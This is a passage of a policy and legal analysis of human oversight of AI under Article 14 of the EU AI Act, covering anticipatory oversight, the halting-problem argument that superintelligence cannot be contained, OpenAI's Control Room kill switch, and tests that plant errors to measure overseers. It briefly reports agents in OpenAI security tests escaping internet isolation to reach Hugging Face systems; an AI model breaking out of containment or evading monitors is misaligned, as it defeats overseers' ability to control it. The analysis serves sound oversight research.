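- **Articulability:** people must be able to express the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions. A closed list of rules or a hidden score for the agent to maximise is not enough.
- **Inspectability:** people must be able to compare the agent's actions with the agenda and see patterns across many of them. A million justifications that only a machine could read would fail this test.
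- **Modifiability:** a revision must reach the agent reliably and soon, without retraining it each time.

Baum and colleagues argue that these requirements fit Article 14(4). Inspectability corresponds to understanding and monitoring the system, and articulability to interpreting its output. Modifiability, together with safeguards outside the model, corresponds to overriding and stopping it. The match is loose in places. Articulability concerns what a person can tell the agent, whereas Article 14 concerns what she can understand from it. The power to override applies "in any particular situation", but revising the agent's agenda affects only later situations. Baum and colleagues also leave out the requirement on automation bias, although someone who reads a week of tidy logs may be as prone to it as a caseworker who sees a score. Anticipatory oversight seems to satisfy Article 14 only if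 someone can still intervene while the agent is working. Baum and colleagues largely accept this, since they want anticipatory oversight to complement intervention rather than replace it.

It is also unclear who would have to write the agenda. Baum and colleagues think this could be the deployer's duty under Article 26, which requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to writing the agenda. A provider could remove much of the doubt by including the measure in its instructions, for instance by requiring a person to approve every change of bank details.

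The method depends on foreseeing what might go wrong. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that luck plays a part, because the agenda may not cover the cases that arise. Revision and escalation triggers reduce this problem but do not remove it. A revision helps only with the next case, which is not enough if the first mistake was large and irreversible. An escalation trigger for unusual situations works only if something can recognise them, which is as hard here as with unusual benefit claims.

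Baum and colleagues also note that companies could produce agendas and inspection records as a show of control, much as Koulu feared with human review. Their account covers only a single person who directs the agent, whereas most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. They say that extending the account to institutions needs further work.

They think evidence from deployed agents suggests that current technology does not meet the three requirements. If it cannot meet them, they conclude, organisations should postpone using high-risk agents rather than lower the standard. They leave open whether using these agents anyway would breach Article 14.

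### Is containment mathematically impossible?

A good agenda is of little use if nobody can tell whether the system will stay within it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues that nobody can tell this about a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than the brightest people. The argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

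The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. For any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T with input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T itself cannot affect the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and otherwise never does.
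4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If it answers "harmful", T finishes. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any T and I. That is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T(I) halts. Alfonseca and colleagues define perfect containment as blocking a program if it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. This containment requires the perfect checker, so it is impossible too.

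For example, T might look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm could empty a hospital's bank account as soon as T stops. To find out whether HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

Under the theorem, every checker will fail on some program, but a particular program may still be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 they reported that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

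The proof also requires the checker to approve every harmless program. A regulator could accept a more cautious checker that rejects any program it cannot prove safe. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, though it would reject some harmless programs. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for restricted programs such as train scheduling.

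Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people most want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but it concerns what people would give up. Engineers could also verify something much simpler than the agent, such as a small program that sits between the supplier agent and the bank and rejects every transfer above €10,000 or to an unlisted account. They could prove that it does so for every possible instruction, however intelligent the agent is. The proof would not cover other kinds of harm, and it would help only if the agent had no other way to send money.

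That last condition can fail. In July 2026, agents in internal security tests at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got past restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet. They reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Weaknesses in the infrastructure made this possible, not the halting problem, which applies equally to payroll software and doesn't depend on intelligence. A highly capable system is harder to contain because it may find flaws that people have missed.

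Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his examples is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of a motorway. If it interprets her wishes, it may pull in at a rest area, or even take her to a gym on the assumption that she needs exercise. She has less control as the car relies more on its own judgement to keep her safe.

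The example shows a trade-off, but the passenger could still choose the destination and let the car find a safe place to stop. Nobody fully controls an employee or an airliner either, and the law usually requires only enough control to keep particular risks acceptable. Yampolskiy is more convincing on the burden of proof, because nobody has shown that people can control systems much more capable than themselves.

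### What politicians and OpenAI said in late 2026

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He was particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction.

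Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reported that Indian prime minister Narendra Modi had proposed a global compact with "effective human oversight" at the G20 a year earlier. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

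The word "always" could imply very different duties. A law requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would effectively ban agents. The first principle suggests a milder duty to detect problems and be able to intervene. But if developers had to show they could do this before building a more capable system, and the institute is right about the evidence, they would have to wait. That would be close to the postponement Baum and colleagues recommend, though Downing Street has not proposed it.

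Modi also said that ultimate responsibility for decisions must always remain with human beings, The Telegraph India reported. That could simply mean that a person answers for whatever an AI system decides.

A stricter law would list decisions that people may not delegate to AI. It would be hard to decide what belongs on the list. Paying an invoice is routine, but if a manufacturer runs short of cash and its AI agent chooses which suppliers to leave unpaid, that choice may determine which of them go bankrupt. The law would also need to forbid token approval, in which a person signs off on the AI's decision without assessing it.

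In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can halt any job on its research infrastructure that uses a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identification number, which it sends with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job receives output.

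The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or an automated monitor, decides to stop the job. In September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a monitor flagged a problem in a training run, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because staff were unsure whether to stop it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. OpenAI had said in August that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. A legal duty that covered only the speed of the switch would therefore leave most of the delay unregulated. To cover the whole delay, the law would have to limit the time from the first alert to the stop and require a pause if staff are still unsure.

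OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which gives some idea of the burden such a duty would impose. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent test results or said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job. The system covers only research. A manufacturer whose supplier agent went wrong would need its own way to stop it, and neither mechanism would recall payments already made.

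An automated monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person. That may be safer, but Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. People then contribute by deciding beforehand what the monitor should look for and when it should act, which raises the problem of foresight again.

### "Loss of control" in existing rules

Loss of control is already a legal category in some rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps model developers comply with the AI Act, lists it among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate. The Code uses the term for situations where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code includes little on how developers should respond to loss of control, and no specific measures such as an emergency stop for the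 model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is narrower. It requires developers to report certain safety incidents within 15 days, including when a loss of control over an advanced model causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would not meet that description, although other parts of the Act might cover it. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices align with both the Code and the California Act.

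These rules concern the developer's power over its model, while Article 14 concerns the overseer's power over a high-risk system in use. The manufacturer's payment agent fits neither description. If it sent €200,000 to the wrong account in the middle of the night, nobody at the manufacturer could stop the payment, but this would not be a loss of control in the Code's sense because the model's developer could still shut the model down.

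## What must an overseer be able to do, and how could a regulator test it?

An overseer can reduce an AI system's risks only if he can change what happens, knows when to do so, stays focused and wants to do the job well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) proposes these four conditions as a definition of effective oversight. The AI Act covers some of them better than others. But even if the law required all four, a regulator who saw only job descriptions and training certificates could not tell whether a caseworker would notice when the system wrongly refused a benefit claim. The most direct test is to insert wrong recommendations into his work and count how many he catches.

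### Four conditions

Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks. Sterz and her co-authors, who come from law, philosophy, psychology and computer science, start from this aim and ask what a person needs to achieve it.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the office ignores by default, does not count.

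**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The caseworker needs to know that late wages can look like undeclared income, but not how the software arrives at a score of 82.

**Self-control** means that the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion may prevent this, and so may a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

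**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, though he could fully meet the other three conditions.

They also list things that help or hinder each condition. The table gives the main ones, with the closest words in the AI Act:

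| Condition | System design | Workplace | Person | Words in Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ways to override, undo or stop | Enough time to use them | Training in how to intervene | "disregard, override or reverse", "stop" button, "authority" |
| Epistemic access | Understandable inputs and outputs, logs | Time, and a chance to think before seeing the output | Expertise in the subject, training | "properly understand", "correctly interpret", "competence", "training" |
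| Self-control | None listed | A job that is neither dull nor exhausting | Conscientiousness, motivation | "remain aware" of automation bias, perhaps "support" |
| Fitting intentions | None listed | No conflicting duties | Motivation, training in what the role requires | No direct equivalent |

Sterz and colleagues also read the powers to override and stop a system as providing for self-control. That is generous, because having those powers does not make a tired caseworker less tired. They point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. A caseworker who can interpret the score but can't see which tax record the software used will not notice if the record belongs to someone else. As for intentions, they suggest that the Act's heavy penalties encourage compliance. A fine gives the agency a reason to comply, but its caseworker may worry more about his monthly target.

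Self-control and fitting intentions are the only conditions for which the list includes no technical aids, and the Act also covers them least. This is a problem for Article 14, which regulates how providers design their systems, because boredom and conflicting targets arise mostly in the deployer's workplace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, is more optimistic about technology. It suggests that designers can encourage good intentions by making the overseer's work more satisfying, though they may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

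For Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. By this definition, the recruiter who approved a biased ranking in two minutes was neither effective nor morally responsible.

### From conditions to working practices

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS adopted the four conditions but replaced self-control with "agency", meaning the ability to override a decision when appropriate. It also relies mainly on organisations, rather than individual overseers, to make oversight work.

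Two of its cases show why. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which affected how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. More training would not have fixed the poor review in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare claimants' declared income with tax data and sent them debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override wrong notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

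The EDPS recommends better training, explanations, more time, clearer interfaces and protection for people who override the system. The evidence it cites for these measures varies in strength. It is fairly good for training that includes examples of the system's failures, because research on process control found that showing people failures during training can reduce automation bias.

The evidence on whether explanations help overseers is mixed. One study found that they can reduce over-reliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard and the explanation simple. But in an experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. The EDPS includes the belief that explanations improve oversight in its list of "flawed assumptions". It still recommends explanations, but when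 overseers have no independent basis for judgement, it sees clear advantages in models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees.

The studies on time and interface design mostly provide evidence of a problem rather than of a particular remedy that works. Research in aviation suggests that time pressure worsens automation bias, but a welfare agency can't use it to work out how many minutes a file needs. In another study, 27 radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The EDPS infers that systems might display a confidence level for each output. That is plausible, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from displaying one.

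The case for protecting people who override the system rests on examples like the Polish one and on the Joint Research Centre's finding that professionals put their company's interests before fairness. Neither measures whether protection leads to better overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that overriding should not harm the careers of staff with throughput targets, and that staff should have to give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they think they can't explain their objection well.

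The EDPS concentrates on someone who can intervene before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds a "systemic" layer, where people study results over days or weeks and can have the system changed, and a "compliance" layer, where people enforce legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who keeps finding late wages treated as hidden income can correct each file, but he should also be able to report the pattern to someone who can fix the software.

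They also divide the overseer's task into parts that can fail separately. The relevant information must be available, and he must notice it and interpret it correctly. He must then be able to act, and the action must be feasible. Separating these parts makes failures easier to diagnose. If the payslip was missing from the file, the agency needs to change the software or the application form. If it was there and nobody opened it, the cause may be workload or habit.

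Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between two official overseers. This complicates the EDPS's advice to have a second person check critical decisions, because the two people may rely on each other unless the organisation says who checks what.

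The trial tested whether the template helped people plan oversight, not whether overseers then caught more errors. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a completed template cannot establish that. The EDPS also calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works.

### Testing oversight instead of presuming that it works

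The economist Johannes Walter, who worked on the dot-counting experiment, wanted the AI Act to require such measurement. In *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), he proposed mandatory tests for every high-risk use, as part of the conformity assessment that a system must pass before it goes on the market. At its simplest, a test would compare the results under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. It would also examine whether feedback on past decisions helps. The final version of Article 14 does not require these tests.

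Without such a duty, regulators may have to rely on checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible items, such as "There is a stop button" or a statement that the overseer has received adequate training. Checklists are cheap, but an agency could tick every item while its caseworkers miss most errors. A regulator could instead watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a test where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but it would miss offices that pass the checklist despite poor oversight, so a regulator would also need to test a random sample of the offices that pass.

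The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already mentions a test of this kind in its audit guidance. *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful, but lists it only as an option to consider. It also says that organisations can meet the ICO's expectations by giving reviewers a manageable caseload and logging overrides with reasons.

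Running such a test during conformity assessment could show whether people can spot errors with the screen and information the software gives them, but the deployer would need a second test under its own working conditions. Conformity assessment happens before a system goes on the market, when the provider may not know how many files a particular agency will give each caseworker. For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

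### How to plant errors

Airports have long tested their security staff in this way. Threat image projection adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it and that airports also use it to identify staff who miss too many of the fake threats. The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for keeping overseers of automated decisions alert.

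A welfare agency could adapt the method. The first two steps below follow *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which describes a similar procedure for checking AI-assisted work in science:

1. The tester prepares realistic claims and establishes the right decision on each without using the software.
2. In some of them, she introduces one known error that leads to a wrong recommendation, such as the tax record of someone with the same name. She keeps the correct version for comparison.
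3. The agency mixes these claims into the caseworker's normal queue. He sees the usual screen, has the usual amount of time and does not know which claims are tests.
4. The tester records how many planted errors he catches, how many correct recommendations he overturns and how long he takes.
5. The agency removes the test claims before any letter or payment goes out, and shows him what he missed.

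The correct recommendations matter because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Neither the provider nor the agency should choose the errors alone, since both want a good result. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) lists the approved library of fictional threats for airports. A regulator could approve a library of test claims in the same way. The claims should also be new to the people taking the test. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test in which certified screeners viewed 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. None of the items came from the airport's training system, so screeners could not simply remember them.

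The law would also have to specify what happens after a failed test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training. If a caseworker failed because of too many files, training would address the wrong cause. The agency should first have to examine what it controls, such as the caseload and the information on the screen, and then test the caseworker again.

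If overseers still fail, the law could restrict either human oversight or the system itself. Walter says that nobody should then rely on human oversight, and that the Act should limit or prohibit it in such cases. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine proposes instead that nobody should use a system in its current form if overseers can't prevent its biases. The second option protects claimants better where the law relies on the overseer to make an otherwise unacceptable system safe. If the law only removed the ineffective overseer, the agency could save his salary and let the software refuse claims by itself. Removing him makes sense only if the system is safe enough without him and the law allows full automation.

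### What does a score of nine out of ten prove?

Suppose the law required overseers to catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors. A caseworker reviews 200 claims in a 7.5-hour day, an average of 2.25 minutes each. The tester plants ten errors and he catches nine. He scores 90 per cent, but he may have been lucky, because someone who catches only 70 per cent of errors in the long run would still catch at least nine out of ten about one time in seven.

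Statisticians deal with this by calculating a lower bound. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the catch rate at which a result at least this good would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For nine errors caught out of ten, it is about 61 per cent. The test therefore gives good evidence that the caseworker catches more than 61 per cent of such errors, but not that he catches 80 per cent.

| Planted errors caught | Score | Lower bound | Demonstrates at least 80%? |
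|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 61% | No |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% | No |
| 14 of 14 | 100% | 81% | Yes |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 81% | Yes |

A caseworker who scores 88 per cent on a long test can thus meet the standard while one with a perfect score on a short test does not. A law that required only "80 per cent" would leave the agency free to choose a short test and report the raw score. To prevent this, the law would also have to specify the lower bound or a minimum number of planted errors.

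The law must also settle who bears the burden of proof. If the agency has to show that its caseworker meets the standard, even catching all ten errors in the test would not be enough. If the regulator has to show that the caseworker falls short, with the same 5 per cent risk of being wrong, the caseworker would have to catch five or fewer. With a score from six to ten, neither side could prove its case, and whichever had the burden of proof would lose.

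If errors were planted in four of the caseworker's files each day, or 2 per cent of them, he would see 100 errors in 25 working days. A small office could instead plant ten errors for each of ten caseworkers and combine the results. That would give some indication of how well the office as a whole catches errors, but the average could be good even if one caseworker missed nearly all of them.

A high catch rate is still not enough, because an overseer can also introduce errors by overriding correct recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a caseworker who catches 88 per cent of the errors but overturns 4.6 per cent of the correct recommendations adds as many errors as he removes. The law therefore needs to limit false overrides too. To show with the same confidence that his false override rate is below 4.6 per cent, he would have to review at least 64 correct recommendations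 without overturning any. The limit could be looser when the system recommends refusal, because missing a wrongful refusal does more harm than making an unjustified payment.

These results apply only under the test conditions. If the agency later gives him 300 claims a day, he has 1.5 minutes for each, and the old result is weak evidence of how he will perform. A certificate should therefore state the caseload and expire when the agency raises it or when the provider substantially changes the software.

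### Do tests predict ordinary work?

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Spreading the planted errors through normal work, as airports do, avoids this, because staff can know that tests happen without knowing when. If that makes them more careful all the time, the public benefits, but the agency would have to keep testing to preserve the effect.

Hidden tests work only if the test cases look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes contain visual artefacts or show unrealistic scenarios, which could make the method less effective. A benefit claim is mostly text and figures, so it may be easier to fake than an X-ray image, but a caseworker might still notice that the claimant has no earlier correspondence.

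A more serious difficulty is that real errors are rare, and people miss more of what they seldom see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7 per cent of targets when these appeared in half of the cases, 16 per cent when they appeared in one in ten, and 30 per cent when they appeared in one in 100. An overseer could therefore pass an 80 per cent threshold by catching 93 per cent of errors in a test where half the cases contain one, then catch only 70 per cent at work, where errors are much rarer.

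Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. Readers missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

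The tester can plant errors about as rarely as they really occur, but the test then takes longer. At one planted error a day, the caseworker would need 100 working days to see 100. Planting many more would shorten the test but change the task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. Planted cases also may not make people better at the job. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each case. This weakens the case for using planted errors to improve performance, but a tester can still use them to measure how much people miss.

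Real errors can also be stranger than planted ones, since the tester can plant only what she has thought of. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much oversight research for a similar gap between research and practice, caused by artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A tester can make planted errors more realistic by copying ones that came to light in appeals. Agencies can also track real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how many reviewed outputs later turn out to be defective, how serious the defects are and how long they took to discover. In a welfare agency, this would miss wrong refusals that nobody challenged, so someone would also have to re-examine a random sample of closed cases. Failing a planted test is still more informative than passing it, because an overseer who overlooks another person's tax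 record in the file is unlikely to catch a subtler error, while one who notices it may still miss one.

Sometimes nobody can say for certain which decision is correct. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Testers can avoid much of this problem by planting only clear mistakes and dropping any claim on which experienced caseworkers disagree. But this excludes the cases that call for discretion, so a good score would not show that a caseworker handles those well. To test for discrimination, the tester could use pairs of claims that differ only in the applicant's nationality and check whether the caseworker accepts different recommendations for the two. Both claims should get the same decision, even if nobody knows which decision is correct.

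Small organisations' main objection to testing will be its cost. Langer and colleagues note that good tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Reviewing 100 planted claims at 2.25 minutes each takes the caseworker only 3 hours and 45 minutes. Writing and checking those claims costs far more, but agencies that do similar work could share a library of them, and providers could test each version of the screen once for all their customers. An agency that pays someone to review 200 claims a day is also already spending a full salary on oversight that may not work.

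## What could the law require instead of relying on an individual overseer?

If caseworkers cannot reliably catch a system's errors, the law can rely mainly on other safeguards. It can require an agency to prove that its system works and win public approval before using it, or give claimants better ways to challenge decisions. It can also require full automation where software does better than people, or ban the system. Each option shifts power from the caseworker to others, who can also fail.

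The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a good test of these alternatives because the system had a human reviewer. The tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). When the model flagged someone, a civil servant had to review the case but received no explanation for the high score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) adds that the model adapted with experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents, and some families broke up under the strain.

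Outsiders noticed the pattern as early as the end of 2016, when a childminder agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax employee kept parents' second nationalities in an Excel file. NL Times, a Dutch news site, reports that the data protection authority asked the tax authority in 2017 whether it recorded second nationality and used it to select cases. The tax authority denied it, but the regulator's later investigation contradicted that answer. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority still had more than 1.4 million people registered as dual nationals in May 2018, although it should have removed the data in 2014. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in early 2021.

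### Justify the system first, then ask the public

The best-known proposal comes from Ben Green of the University of Michigan. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely.

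Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, though he acknowledges the call workers in Allegheny County as an exception. Second, a promise of human oversight makes people less critical of bad systems. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the concerns that discretion was supposed to settle.

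The second flaw would remain even if overseers were excellent. If a system's purpose is unjust, catching its errors makes it harder to argue against. Green also thinks that human oversight protects the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he admitted that the technology was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

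Green would replace this with institutional oversight, in which organisations and public procedures control whether and how an agency uses a system. It has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be off limits however accurate they were. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, public tests show that the algorithm is reliable:

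| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch.

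In the Dutch case, much would have depended on how the tax authority described the decision. Predicting which forms contain a mistake takes little discretion, but deciding whether a parent who made one committed fraud takes a great deal. An accurate score might have justified checking a form but not accusing the parent. The tax authority would also have struggled to show that reviewers who did not know the reasons for a score could correct it.

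The report should also count the time that proper review takes. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper on policing, argues that agencies expect general-purpose AI to save time but also expect people to check its work carefully, which takes up the time saved. Suppose software cuts a 30-minute assessment to five minutes. If a proper check takes another 20 minutes, the agency saves five minutes per file instead of 25.

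In Green's second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can use the system. His local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The departments must publish reports on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a plan, accepts comments and explains how its final rule responds to them. This is a weaker check because the agency still makes the decision.

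Public approval also protects a minority only if the majority cares about that minority. Voters who are angry about benefit fraud might well approve a harsh system that mostly affects other people. Green's list of prohibited uses helps, but somebody also has to decide what belongs on it.

### Expect overseers to fail

Johann Laux, who later worked with Baum on the definitions of oversight, keeps the overseers but designs their jobs on the assumption that they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies do something similar when they limit terms of office and let courts review what governments do. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review or correct it afterwards. A caseworker would be in the first group and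 an auditor in the second. He proposes six principles, which a welfare agency might apply as follows:

- Justification: the agency tests whether its caseworkers and auditors can do their jobs.
- Periodical mandates: outside auditors rotate, so that they have less reason to please the agency in the hope of another contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, in case one of them is biased or careless.
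- Limited competence of institutions: no single body controls all the checking, and bodies with similar technical skills check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability: claimants can appeal, and can take action over failed oversight.
- Transparency: the agency publishes how its oversight works, how overseers performed in tests and whether they use AI themselves.

The principles can conflict. Auditors who frequently rotate have less time to learn how a system works. Laux also suggests that competition could improve oversight providers, but if agencies choose their own auditors, lenient ones may win more business.

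Collective decisions can make a large difference, depending on the voting rule. Take the earlier example of 1,000 recommended refusals, 50 of them wrong, and a caseworker who catches 60 per cent of the errors but overturns 10 per cent of the correct refusals. If his colleagues are equally good and everyone judges independently, the results are:

| Who can overturn a refusal | Errors caught | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions |
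|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| One caseworker | 60% | 10% | 115 |
| Either of two | 84% | 19% | About 189 |
| A majority of three | 65% | 2.8% | About 44 |

A majority vote among three reviewers slightly reduces the number of wrong decisions, which a single reviewer does not, because two people seldom make the same unnecessary override of the system. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric identification match, so either can block it. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid wrongful arrests, but Laux points out that the rule should add a third person if the aim is better judgement.

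The improvement disappears if the three do not judge independently. If they all see the score first, they may make the same mistakes, and the agency then pays three salaries for no more accuracy than one person would provide. Laux warns that groups can also amplify their members' errors.

In the Dutch affair, an outside body asked the right question, but relying on the answer would have been a mistake. A second-degree overseer who only sends letters depends on the agency's honesty, so auditors need access to the database itself.

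### Give people the means to fight back

Claimants have a strong motive to find errors in their own cases and often know facts that the agency doesn't. Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) argues that the right to human intervention does too little to help them challenge those errors, because it is unclear which decisions the right covers, people may lack the information they need to use it, and the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada proposes "contestability by design", which means building the possibility of a challenge into every stage of a system's life. According to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, he wants the people a system is likely to affect to help design it.

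A right to contest also has to involve more than human intervention or a general objection to the result, as Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*. A contestable system might have sent a Dutch parent a letter saying that a childcare contract lacked a signature, and given her a month to supply it before payments stopped. She would have had something specific to answer. The reviewer could not have written that letter, because he did not know what had raised the score.

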